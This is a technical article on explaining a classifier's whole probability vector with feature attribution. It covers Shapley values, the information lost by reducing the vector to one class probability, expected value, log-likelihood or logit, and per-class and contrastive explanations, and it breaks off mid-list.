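# Explaining a Classifier's Whole Probability Vector Instead of a Single Score

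## Probability vectors and feature attribution

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. For each input, most classifiers output a probability for every class, and these probabilities sum to one. The list of probabilities is the probability vector. Feature attribution describes how much each part of the input, or feature, contributed to an output. Features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the entries in a medical record. Most attribution methods explain a single number, so anyone who applies them to a classifier must first pick a number from the vector or compute one from it. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to explain the whole vector, but they disagree about what such an explanation should contain.

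Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, used the records of 2,422 patients from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. Each record had 39 features, and the task was to classify patients as cognitively normal, having mild cognitive impairment or having Alzheimer's disease. A classifier for this task outputs three probabilities for each patient, one per class.

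### From logits to probabilities

Many classifiers, neural networks among them, first compute an unnormalised score for each class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_D$ of $D$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probability vector (0.67, 0.24, 0.09).

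The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Lin and Fukuyama used this freedom to set the third logit to zero in a simulation with three classes. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the logits of those two classes, since $p_j / p_k = e^{z_j - z_k}$, but a single probability depends on every logit. If the logit of one class rises and the others stay fixed, the probabilities of all the other classes fall.

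Statisticians also use "logit" for the log-odds of a probability, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With two classes, the log-odds of the first class equal the difference between the two softmax inputs, $z_1 - z_2$. From here on, "logit" always means a score that goes into the softmax.

The set of all probability vectors over a given list of classes is called the simplex. For two classes it is a line segment, with certainty of one class at each end. For three classes it is a triangle, with certainty of one class at each corner and equal probabilities at the centre. The simplex for $D$ classes has $D-1$ dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so its outputs lie strictly inside the simplex.

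Two common ways to turn a probability vector into a single label are to take the most probable class and to draw a class at random according to the vector's probabilities. For the vector (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), the first method always returns the first class, while the second returns another class about a third of the time. Lin and Fukuyama used the second method to label their simulated data, in order to add noise. If the vector changes to (0.50, 0.41, 0.09), the most probable class stays the same, but a random draw returns the second class far more often.

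### Removing features

One way to find out what a feature contributed is to remove it and see how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods rest on this idea, and that three choices define each of them: how the method removes features, which aspect of the model's behaviour it records, and how it summarises those values. The debate about probability vectors mostly concerns the second choice, but it also affects the third.

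The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group of players might divide what they earn together. The features are the players. A coalition is a subset $S$ of the features that stay in place while the method removes the others. The payoff $v(S)$ is whatever the method records for that coalition, for example the probability of one class. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the coalition $S$ is the change in the payoff when $i$ joins:

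$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

Most models accept only complete inputs, so removing a feature requires a convention for replacing its value. Some methods insert a zero or a fixed default, such as grey for a pixel. Others, including the widely used KernelSHAP, insert values from other records and average the resulting outputs. This marginal replacement ignores any connection between the missing features and the remaining ones, so it can pair an age of 20 with 30 years of employment; *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) warns that such combinations force the model to extrapolate. Conditional replacement draws only values that fit the remaining features, but this requires estimating which values fit, and *RelShap* (2026) lists the resulting error as a drawback. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) ties marginal replacement to the effect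 of forcing a feature to another value, and conditional replacement to the effect of learning the feature's value. In general, the two effects are equal only when the features are independent of one another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventions on the same models, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. The odds that a reviewer found an explanation clear ranged from 0.57 times the average, when zeros replaced absent features, to 1.52 times, when each absent feature took an independent draw from its own observed values. No convention reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate. Those models output a single risk score, but the choice matters just as much for every method that explains a whole vector, because the vector "without" a feature depends on what replaced it.

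Even with this convention, a feature's marginal contribution depends on which other features are already present. If two features carry the same information, the first one added changes the output and the second adds nothing. A method that removes one feature at a time from the complete input would therefore score both at zero, even though the model relies on the information they share. If two features matter only in combination, removing either one destroys the whole effect, so this method gives each full credit for it.

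### The Shapley value

The most common remedy is to average a feature's contribution over all the combinations of other features it might join. Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 for games among people, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes the result as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had applied the formula to classifiers' predictions by 2010, and SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, made it a standard tool.

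Imagine that the features join one by one in a random order, every order being equally likely. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average marginal contribution at the moment it joins. With $N$ for the set of all features and $d$ for their number, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. To see this, count the orders: the members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, the features after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways, and there are $d!$ orders in all.

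Take a spam filter with two features, a suspicious link and an unknown sender. The payoff is the probability that the message is spam.

| Features in place | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Link only | 0.5 |
| Sender only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the link is added first, it contributes 0.3 and the sender then contributes 0.4. If the sender is added first, it contributes 0.2 and the link then contributes 0.5. The link's Shapley value is the average of 0.3 and 0.5, which is 0.4, and the sender's is the average of 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.3. These sum to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Removing each feature on its own from the complete message would have given 0.5 for the link and 0.4 for the sender, a total of 0.9, which is more than the 0.7 rise.

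Four conditions, or axioms, single out this way of sharing the credit.

- Efficiency: the scores of all features sum to the payoff with every feature in place minus the payoff with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy player: a feature that never changes the payoff gets a score of zero.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

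Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies all four. The argument, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, starts with simple games, in which the payoff is a fixed amount when every member of a particular group is present and zero otherwise. Features outside the group are dummies and get nothing. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they share the amount equally. Every other game is a sum of these simple games, once the payoff of the empty coalition has been subtracted, so by additivity each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the simple games. In the spam filter, the link alone accounts for 0.3, the sender alone for 0.2, and the pair for the remaining 0.2. Splitting that last amount equally gives the link 0.4 and the sender 0.3, as before.

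The attribution is unique only for a given table of payoffs, and the payoffs depend on the convention for removing features. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point (1, 1). If removed features are replaced with zeros, neither input has any effect without the other, and each gets 1/2. If the first input is replaced with 1 instead, removing it changes nothing, and the second input gets all the credit, even though the model and its prediction are the same.

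Exact averaging takes a lot of computation because $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, many programs average over a random sample of orders or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model, such as a decision tree. Other averages exist, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight regardless of size, but its scores need not add up to the total change. Shapley's weights guarantee that they do, and this property, called efficiency, is the main reason those weights are more widely used.

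### Payoffs with more than one number

The steps so far treat the payoff as a single number. The formula subtracts one payoff from another, multiplies the difference by a weight and adds up the results. The axioms use the same arithmetic, since efficiency and additivity involve sums and the dummy axiom refers to zero. A classifier with more than two classes outputs a probability vector. Adding or subtracting two probability vectors gives a vector outside the simplex, because the entries of the sum add up to two and those of the difference add up to zero. The zero vector is also outside the simplex.

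The problem does not arise with two classes. If the probability of spam is $p$, the probability of a legitimate message is $1-p$, so any feature that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. In the example above, the scores for "legitimate" are −0.4 and −0.3, which are just the scores for "spam" with the signs reversed. Practitioners often explain the log-odds instead of the probability. This changes the size of the scores but loses no information, because the log-odds determine both probabilities. Lin and Fukuyama describe a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For one person the log-odds were −6.75, a probability of roughly 0.1 per cent, and a chart with one bar per feature showed how the features moved the prediction from the average to that value.

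The Alzheimer's data has three possible diagnoses, so one bar per feature is not enough. Standard software returns a score for each feature and each class, or 117 numbers per patient for 39 features and three classes. Covert and colleagues note that methods more often keep only the output for the class of interest. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, object that researchers have argued at length about how to set up these games while the requirement of a real-valued payoff "has often been unquestioned", and that any reduction to one number discards information. They make the payoff a random variable, a label drawn from the model's output. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, raise the same objection but keep the payoff as a point on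 the simplex, and replace ordinary addition with an operation whose result is always on the simplex.

A small example is enough to compare these approaches. A classifier has three classes, A, B and C. Without a certain feature it outputs the first of the following vectors, and with the feature it outputs the second:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| With the feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

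When the feature joins, the most probable class changes from A to C.

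## What each reduction to one number discards

One reason to reduce the probability vector to one number is that Shapley's axioms apply to single-number payoffs. Sarpong and Commey likewise define a model as a function with a single output. When there are several classes, that output is the logit of one target class. Explaining a single number also makes the result easier to show, because one score per feature fits on a bar chart or on a heatmap, which colours each region of an image by its score. Scoring each feature for every class would take one heatmap per class, or 1,000 for ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs.

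Many methods for explaining neural networks also rely on gradients. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes with each feature. A vector of $D$ probabilities has $D$ gradients, one for each probability, so the user must pick one or combine them.

Franceschi and colleagues name the probability of a class, an expected value and the log-likelihood as the usual reductions. Methods for neural networks often use a fourth, the logit of one class. Each gives a different result for the running example, where a feature changes the vector from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

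### The probability of one class

The simplest reduction keeps one entry of the vector. For a chosen class $c$, the payoff is the probability of that class when only the features in $S$ are in place:

$$v(S) = p_c(S)$$

Users of SHAP and Integrated Gradients often explain the score of one chosen class, usually the one the model predicts. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

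In the running example, A falls by 0.3, B stays the same and C rises by 0.3. Explaining B alone shows no effect, although the feature changes the most probable class. Explaining C alone shows the rise of 0.3 but not which classes lost probability. If the feature had changed the vector to (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) instead, C would have gained the same 0.3, but mostly from B rather than A.

Explaining only A's probability discards the difference between the outputs (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), although A is barely more probable than B in the first and twice as probable as either rival in the second. This reduction loses nothing with two classes, because the probabilities sum to 1. With $D$ classes, knowing the change in one probability leaves $D-2$ of the other changes free, which is 998 for ImageNet.

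### The expected value

If each class $k$ stands for a number $a_k$, the payoff can be the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

$$v(S) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} a_k\, p_k(S)$$

This reduction suits, for example, a model that outputs a probability for each number of days in hospital. The probability of one class is the special case where that class has the number 1 and all the others have 0.

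With A=1, B=2 and C=3, the expected value in the running example rises from 1.7 to 2.3, a change of +0.6. With A=1, C=2 and B=3, it rises from 1.8 to 2.1, a change of +0.3. The probability of B does not change, so the change in expected value is always 0.3 times C's number minus A's number. If C has a lower number than A, the feature's score is negative. Any numbering of classes such as cat, dog and horse is arbitrary, which makes the score arbitrary too.

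Ordered classes make the reduction easier to justify, but the order does not determine the distances between classes. The diagnoses in the Alzheimer's data run from normal through mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease, and the second step need not be as large as the first. The order does determine the sign of a score if the feature consistently moves probability towards higher classes. In the running example, with the classes ordered A, B, C, the probability of "A" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and that of "A or B" falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The expected value therefore rises for any increasing numbers assigned to the classes, and the choice of numbers affects only the size of the rise.

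For other changes, the direction in which the expected value moves depends on the numbers assigned to the classes. Suppose a feature changes the probabilities from (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). With the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the expected value stays the same. With 1, 2 and 10 it rises by 0.7, and with 1, 9 and 10 it falls by 0.7. The reduction is well justified when the numbers come from outside the model, as with days, prices or the cost of each outcome to a hospital, and the user cares only about the average.

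The expected value hides how certain the prediction is. If three classes are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the vectors (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both have an expected value of 2, although the first puts most of the probability on the middle class and the second puts most of it on the two extremes.

### The log-likelihood of the true label

If the true label $y$ of an input is known, the payoff can be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it:

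$$v(S) = \log p_y(S)$$

The negative of this number is the cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimise. In the running example, the feature's contribution is −0.916 if the true label is A, 0 if it is B and +0.916 if it is C. The same change in the model's output therefore counts as harmful, irrelevant or helpful depending on the true label, which the output does not contain.

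For a fixed label, the log-likelihood discards the same information as the class probability, because each determines the other. If the true label is A, neither distinguishes (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). They differ only in scale, because the logarithm measures ratios, so a fall from 0.05 to 0.02 counts as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

Explaining $\log p_c$ instead of $p_c$ often makes no difference to a gradient heatmap. The derivative of $\log p_c$ is the derivative of $p_c$ divided by $p_c$, so at a given input every feature's score is divided by the same number. In preliminary tests reported in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) found few visible differences between the two. The exceptions included a method that sums gradients over a series of inputs, across which $p_c$ varies.

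A user who wants to explain a new patient's diagnosis does not yet know the true label. The log-likelihood is more useful for measuring global importance, which is how much a model relies on each feature across a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, built a method called SAGE on this idea. Its payoff is the amount by which a coalition of features lowers the model's average loss:

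$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

Here $f_S$ is the model's output with the features outside $S$ averaged out, $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and their true labels. The first term is the loss with no features present, and the second is the loss with only the features in $S$ present. SAGE assigns each feature its Shapley value for this payoff. By additivity, this value equals the average of the feature's Shapley values for the loss on each input. SAGE estimates that average directly. In the SAGE paper's tests, explaining each input separately took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs.

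With cross-entropy loss and the best possible classifier, the payoff equals the mutual information between the features in $S$ and the label, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing those features. A real classifier can do worse. In the running example, the feature's average gain is 0.916 times the difference between the share of such inputs whose true label is C and the share whose true label is A. If these shares are 0.5 and 0.2, as the second vector predicts, the gain is about 0.275, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two vectors. If A and C are equally common, the gain is zero even though the feature changes every prediction, because it helps as often as it harms.

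To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues trained a new model on each of several thousand subsets of features from each of five datasets. They then measured how well the total importance of the included features correlated with the new model's performance. SAGE had the highest or nearly the highest correlation on all five datasets, ranging from 0.99 on bank marketing data to 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. Removing one feature at a time and retraining did far worse on the digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Covert and colleagues also corrupted single features in the bank data, for example by shifting the month by one or recording call length in seconds instead of minutes. Each time, the corrupted feature's SAGE value changed enough to reveal the fault.

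SAGE can assign importance to a feature the model never uses if that feature is correlated with one the model does use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this as a failure to meet a minimal requirement, while Covert and colleagues consider it desirable in some cases. The objection matters more for auditing a model than for studying the data. SAGE measures performance, so it does not show which classes gained or lost probability.

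### The logit of one class

The fourth reduction stops before the softmax and keeps the unnormalised score of one class:

$$v(S) = z_c(S)$$

According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025), most class activation maps (CAMs), a family of heatmaps for image classifiers, use this payoff. The best-known, Grad-CAM, weights each channel (a grid of activations) in a late layer of the network by the average gradient of the target score, adds the weighted channels together and keeps the positive part.

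The main argument for logits is that gradients of probabilities can vanish. By the chain rule, the derivative of $p_c$ with respect to a feature $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

When the model is almost certain of class $c$, every other $p_k$ is close to zero, and so is the sum. In Cai's example, a network correctly classified a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The heatmap for the probability missed the animal, while the one for the logit highlighted it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the same reason for explaining the logit instead of the probability in language models, where a "class" is a possible next word or word fragment.

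Contributions to a logit are also easy to add up but, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out, they do not translate directly into contributions to the probability. With two classes, raising one class's logit by 1 increases its probability from 0.5 to 0.73, but only from 0.99 to 0.996.

The more serious problem is that the logit is not a function of the probability vector. Let $g$ be any function of the input $x$, and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde z_k(x) = z_k(x) + g(x)$. The added term cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities at each input stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$. For any function $h$, choosing $g = h - z_c$ makes the new logit of class $c$ equal to $h$, so that logit can have any gradient without a change in the probabilities.

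Shapley values of logits have the same weakness, because by additivity each feature's score changes by its Shapley value for $g$. In the running example, the probabilities fix only the differences between logits, so the change in each logit depends on a common shift $t$ between the two outputs:

| Shift $t$ | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit | Change in C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | 0 | +0.92 |
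| 2 | +1.08 | +2 | +2.92 |
| −2 | −2.92 | −2 | −1.08 |

All three rows describe the same two probability vectors. The feature appears to support every class in the second row and to count against every class in the third. A single logit also loses information. The first class has a logit of 2 in both (2, 1, 0) and (2, 5, 0), but its probability is 0.67 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

Sarpong and Commey list an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires a method to give the same attributions for two models that compute the same function. If "the model" means the logit of the target class, a method can satisfy this axiom and still give opposite explanations for two classifiers that output identical probabilities.

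### Misleading heatmaps without changing the predictions

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the argument on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. This required no retraining and left the probabilities exactly the same. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from logits moved to the top left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog, while those computed from probabilities did not move. The demonstration covers only a few images, but the proof shows that the probabilities and their gradients stay the same for any image. More training would not remove the added connection, because the connection has no effect on the loss.

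The freedom is even larger for methods that split a logit among the regions of an image. One such method is HiResCAM, whose heatmap values sum to the logit. Setpal and Liu (2026) prove in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* that adding the same arbitrary matrix to every class's heatmap leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Some developers penalise a network during training when its heatmap highlights the background, and the network could avoid the penalty by adding such a matrix without relying any less on the background. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's cancels the added matrix.

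Oh and Noh (2025) show in *Beyond Softmax* that a shift can also reverse signs. Subtracting a large constant from the weights of every class turns positive contributions negative, so methods that keep only the positive part show nothing in regions they previously highlighted. To fix this, they copy the final part of the network and train the copy to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class. Taking the heatmaps from the copy improved most of their test scores, but those heatmaps explain a different classifier from the original, which still makes the predictions the user sees.

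Although tampering can make logit gradients look like anything, they usually look sensible in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suggest that this is because the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. If so, the gradient of a logit points towards images that are more typical of the class, rather than towards features that separate it from other classes.

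To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used extra terms in training to improve or worsen the implicit model, rather than adding a shift to the logits. In one version they just kept the gradients small. To measure the quality of the implicit model, they generated images by following the logit gradients and counted how often an independent classifier recognised the intended class.

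| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Implicit model improved | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Implicit model worsened | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradients kept small | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Srinivas and Fleuret then deleted the pixels that each network's logit gradients ranked as least relevant, and measured how much accuracy remained. The network with an improved implicit model and the one with small gradients gave the best rankings, and the one with a worsened implicit model gave the worst. The gradients of the two best networks explained the standard network better than its own gradients did. The network with the worst heatmaps classified photographs more accurately than the one with an improved implicit model, so a network that separates the classes better does not always produce better logit heatmaps. But the four networks output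 different probabilities, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a shift. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where they can.

In ordinary image classifiers the shift may be small. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compared Grad-CAM for one logit with Grad-CAM for that logit minus the average of the others, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four standard networks. It reports that the two versions match unless someone has tampered with the network. This is probably in part because the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so training doesn't tend to push all the logits up or down together.

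For the same reason, training does not remove a shift that is already there. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the target word's logits in unmodified GPT-2 are around −100. The experiment used a method that passes credit backwards through the network and produces scores that sum to the number explained. When the method was applied to the raw logit, the scores had a negative sum for 99.5 per cent of examples and the heatmap was inverted. The heatmap scored 6 per cent on a faithfulness test where chance is about 50 per cent. The researchers therefore subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the target logit before explaining it.

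Explaining probabilities avoids the effect of a common shift in the logits, but the gradients can still be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously while barely changing its value. Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability, which gives a usable gradient when the model is almost certain. A common shift still changes this sum because it includes a raw logit.

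Benchmark results conflict on whether to use logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas expect Grad-CAM to do better with logits, because of vanishing gradients, and methods that add up gradients along a path to do better with probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite in both cases. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports Lerma and Lucas on path methods, because its own path method scored worse with logits in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The shift follows from the softmax itself, so a better benchmark score does not remove it.

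### Reducing the output and averaging over coalitions

Besides the information lost by reducing the vector to one number, a Shapley explanation can also lose information by averaging over coalitions, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Franceschi and colleagues illustrate this with a game based on the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The model has two features and two classes, and the payoff is the probability of "true".

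| Features in place | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

The first feature raises the probability from 0 to 1 if it joins first, a contribution of +1, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if it joins second, a contribution of −1. Both orders are equally likely, so its Shapley value is 0, and the same holds for the second feature. Both features therefore get the same score as a feature with no effect, even though each changes the probability by 1 whenever it joins.

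With two classes, the probability of "true" determines the whole vector. Recording both probabilities, in the order "true", "false", gives contributions of (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). These average to (0, 0), so the zero average does not come from reducing the vector to one number.

In the running example, the zero for B comes entirely from keeping B's probability and dropping the other two. No averaging is involved, because the example compares two outputs for a single coalition. Recording the change in all three probabilities gives (−0.3, 0, +0.3), which shows that probability moved from A to C.

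Both losses can occur together. Suppose a model gives classes A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) when neither or both of two features are present, and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) when exactly one is. Whichever feature is added first changes the probabilities by (−0.3, 0, +0.3), and the second changes them by (+0.3, 0, −0.3). An explanation of B alone shows zero change at every step. Keeping all three probabilities reveals each change, but both features still have a Shapley value of (0, 0, 0). The Shapley formula averages each class separately, so adding more classes to the payoff cannot prevent changes within a class from cancelling.

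It is hard to say how often such cancellation matters in practice. Franceschi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. They ranked the features both by the sum of the absolute Shapley values for the three classes and by the probability that adding the feature changes a label drawn from the model's output. The rankings differed for about 80 per cent of the training examples, and in around a third of those cases the top feature was different. These figures probably overstate the effect of cancellation, because the two scores can rank features differently even for a single coalition.

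Methods that do not average over coalitions avoid this loss. Removing one feature at a time from the complete XOR input gives each feature a contribution of −1. These contributions sum to −2, but efficiency requires the scores to sum to 0, because the payoff is 0 both with no features and with all of them. Symmetry requires the two scores to be equal, so any method that satisfies both axioms with this payoff must give each feature a score of exactly 0. A method that averages the absolute size of each change would give each feature a score of 1, but it would violate efficiency in its usual form.

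## Explaining each class, or the difference between two classes

Running an ordinary attribution method once for every class gives each feature a list of scores, one per class. This is the most direct way to avoid choosing a single number to explain.

A second feature makes the running example large enough to show how this works. Call the original feature X and the new one Y.

| Features in place | A | B | C |
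|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| X only | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Y only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Adding X before Y changes the vector by (−0.3, 0, +0.3), and adding it after Y changes the vector by (−0.3, −0.2, +0.5). X's Shapley values are the averages, (−0.3, −0.1, +0.4). The same calculation for Y gives (−0.1, +0.1, 0). The two lists add up to (−0.4, 0, +0.4), which is the full change from "neither" to "both". Each list sums to zero, because whatever probability some classes gain, the others lose.

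Anyone who has the starting vector and all the lists can therefore rebuild the model's output exactly. Noé and colleagues object that explaining one class against the rest, or one class against another, loses information about the full distribution. This is true of any single explanation of this kind, but a complete set of class scores gives the average change in every probability.

### Why the axioms require separate scores

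Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that a rule cannot satisfy Shapley's axioms if its score for class C depends on what happens to classes A and B. The axioms therefore require explaining the classes one at a time, which might otherwise seem to be only a convenience.

In their setting, the payoff of each coalition is a vector with $m$ entries, and the empty coalition has a payoff of zero. For a classifier, this means subtracting the no-feature vector from every payoff. A rule gives each feature a vector of $m$ scores. The four axioms stay the same, except that each equation now has to hold in every entry. Efficiency, for example, requires the features' scores for C to add up to the total change in C, and likewise for A and B. The theorem states that only one rule satisfies all four axioms:

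$$\Phi_i(v) = \bigl(\phi_i(v_1), \dots, \phi_i(v_m)\bigr)$$

Here $v_k$ is the $k$-th entry of the payoff and $\phi_i$ is the ordinary Shapley value of feature $i$. Each output's score depends only on that output.

Efficiency alone would allow a rule that adds 0.05 to X's score for C and takes 0.05 from Y's whenever the probability of A falls, because the totals would still be right. The proof has to show that the other axioms exclude every such adjustment. It uses the unanimity games from Shapley's original argument. In these games, the value is nonzero only when every member of a given group $T$ is present. Suppose that value is the vector $w$.

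As with single numbers, the dummy axiom implies that features outside $T$ get zero, and symmetry and efficiency imply that each member of $T$ gets an equal share, $w/|T|$. If $w$ is non-zero only in its entry for C, every member's scores for A and B are therefore zero. Additivity then extends the result to every table of payoffs.

The example with X and Y breaks down into three such games:

| Group that must be present | Payoff (A, B, C) | X's share | Y's share |
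|---|---|---|---|
| X | (−0.3, 0, +0.3) | (−0.3, 0, +0.3) | 0 |
| Y | (−0.1, +0.2, −0.1) | 0 | (−0.1, +0.2, −0.1) |
| X and Y | (0, −0.2, +0.2) | (0, −0.1, +0.1) | (0, −0.1, +0.1) |

Adding up the columns gives the same scores as before. The theorem covers classifiers, although Biccari and colleagues prove it using payoffs that change only one output. No classifier could produce such payoffs, because one probability cannot change without another changing, but the argument also works for payoffs whose entries sum to zero, like those in the table.

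Biccari and colleagues also prove that the scores are stable. If the probabilities of two classifiers differ by at most 0.01 for every coalition, each feature's score for each class differs by at most 0.02. In their experiment, they trained one network to predict age, a metabolic risk score and sex from the blood tests and clinical measurements of 15,931 people, and compared it with three networks that each predicted one of these. The feature rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. This suggests that joint training does not change the rankings much, but we can infer little from it about classifiers with many classes, because age, risk and sex do not share a fixed total of probability.

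### What the theorem leaves open

Biccari and colleagues present the theorem as ruling out joint explanations only if all four axioms are accepted in this form. They identify additivity as the axiom most responsible for separating the outputs, and they mention weaker versions of efficiency and additivity that would let a rule mix outputs. Sarpong and Commey similarly say that choosing an attribution method means choosing which axioms to keep.

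Additivity is also the easiest of the four axioms to question for a classifier. Franceschi and colleagues point out that a linear combination of random labels is not generally a random label, so it is unclear what the axiom means for a model that outputs a distribution over labels. They replace it with a condition on ensembles. If a model uses one classifier with probability $\pi$ and another the rest of the time, its explanation should mix the two classifiers' explanations in the same proportions. Per-class Shapley values also meet this condition, so the objection weakens the argument that they are the only option but doesn't show that they are wrong.

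Nor does the theorem favour probabilities over other ways to describe the output. It applies to any list of numbers, including logits and log-probabilities, and the choice can change which class a feature seems to affect most. Suppose a feature changes the output from (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) to (0.80, 0.16, 0.04):

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Change in log-probability | −0.12 | +0.58 | +1.39 |

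The largest effect is on A in the first row and on C in the second. Both rows treat the classes separately and satisfy the axioms. Noé and colleagues use another description, based on the logarithms of probability ratios.

### Subtracting one class from another

People who ask why a model chose one class often have a particular alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that identifies an animal as a zebra because it has stripes and eats plants. An explanation of why it is a zebra rather than a horse should cite the stripes, since horses also eat plants, while an explanation of why it is a zebra rather than a tiger should cite the diet.

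Per-class Shapley values provide such contrasts by subtraction. Take the difference between two probabilities, $p_C - p_A$, as the payoff. By additivity, each feature's score for this payoff is its score for C minus its score for A:

$$\phi_i(p_C - p_A) = \phi_i(p_C) - \phi_i(p_A)$$

In the original running example, with one feature and one coalition, this gives 0.3 − (−0.3) = +0.6. With both features, X gets +0.7 and Y gets +0.1. These add up to 0.8, the rise in $p_C - p_A$ from −0.3 to +0.5. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) states this formula for language models that classify financial texts.

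Yin and colleagues show that subtraction is more than one option among many. They work with argumentation frameworks, which are networks of statements that support or attack each other, and they want to explain why one statement ends up stronger than another. They ask for three properties:

- Antisymmetry: swapping the two statements reverses the sign of the contrast.
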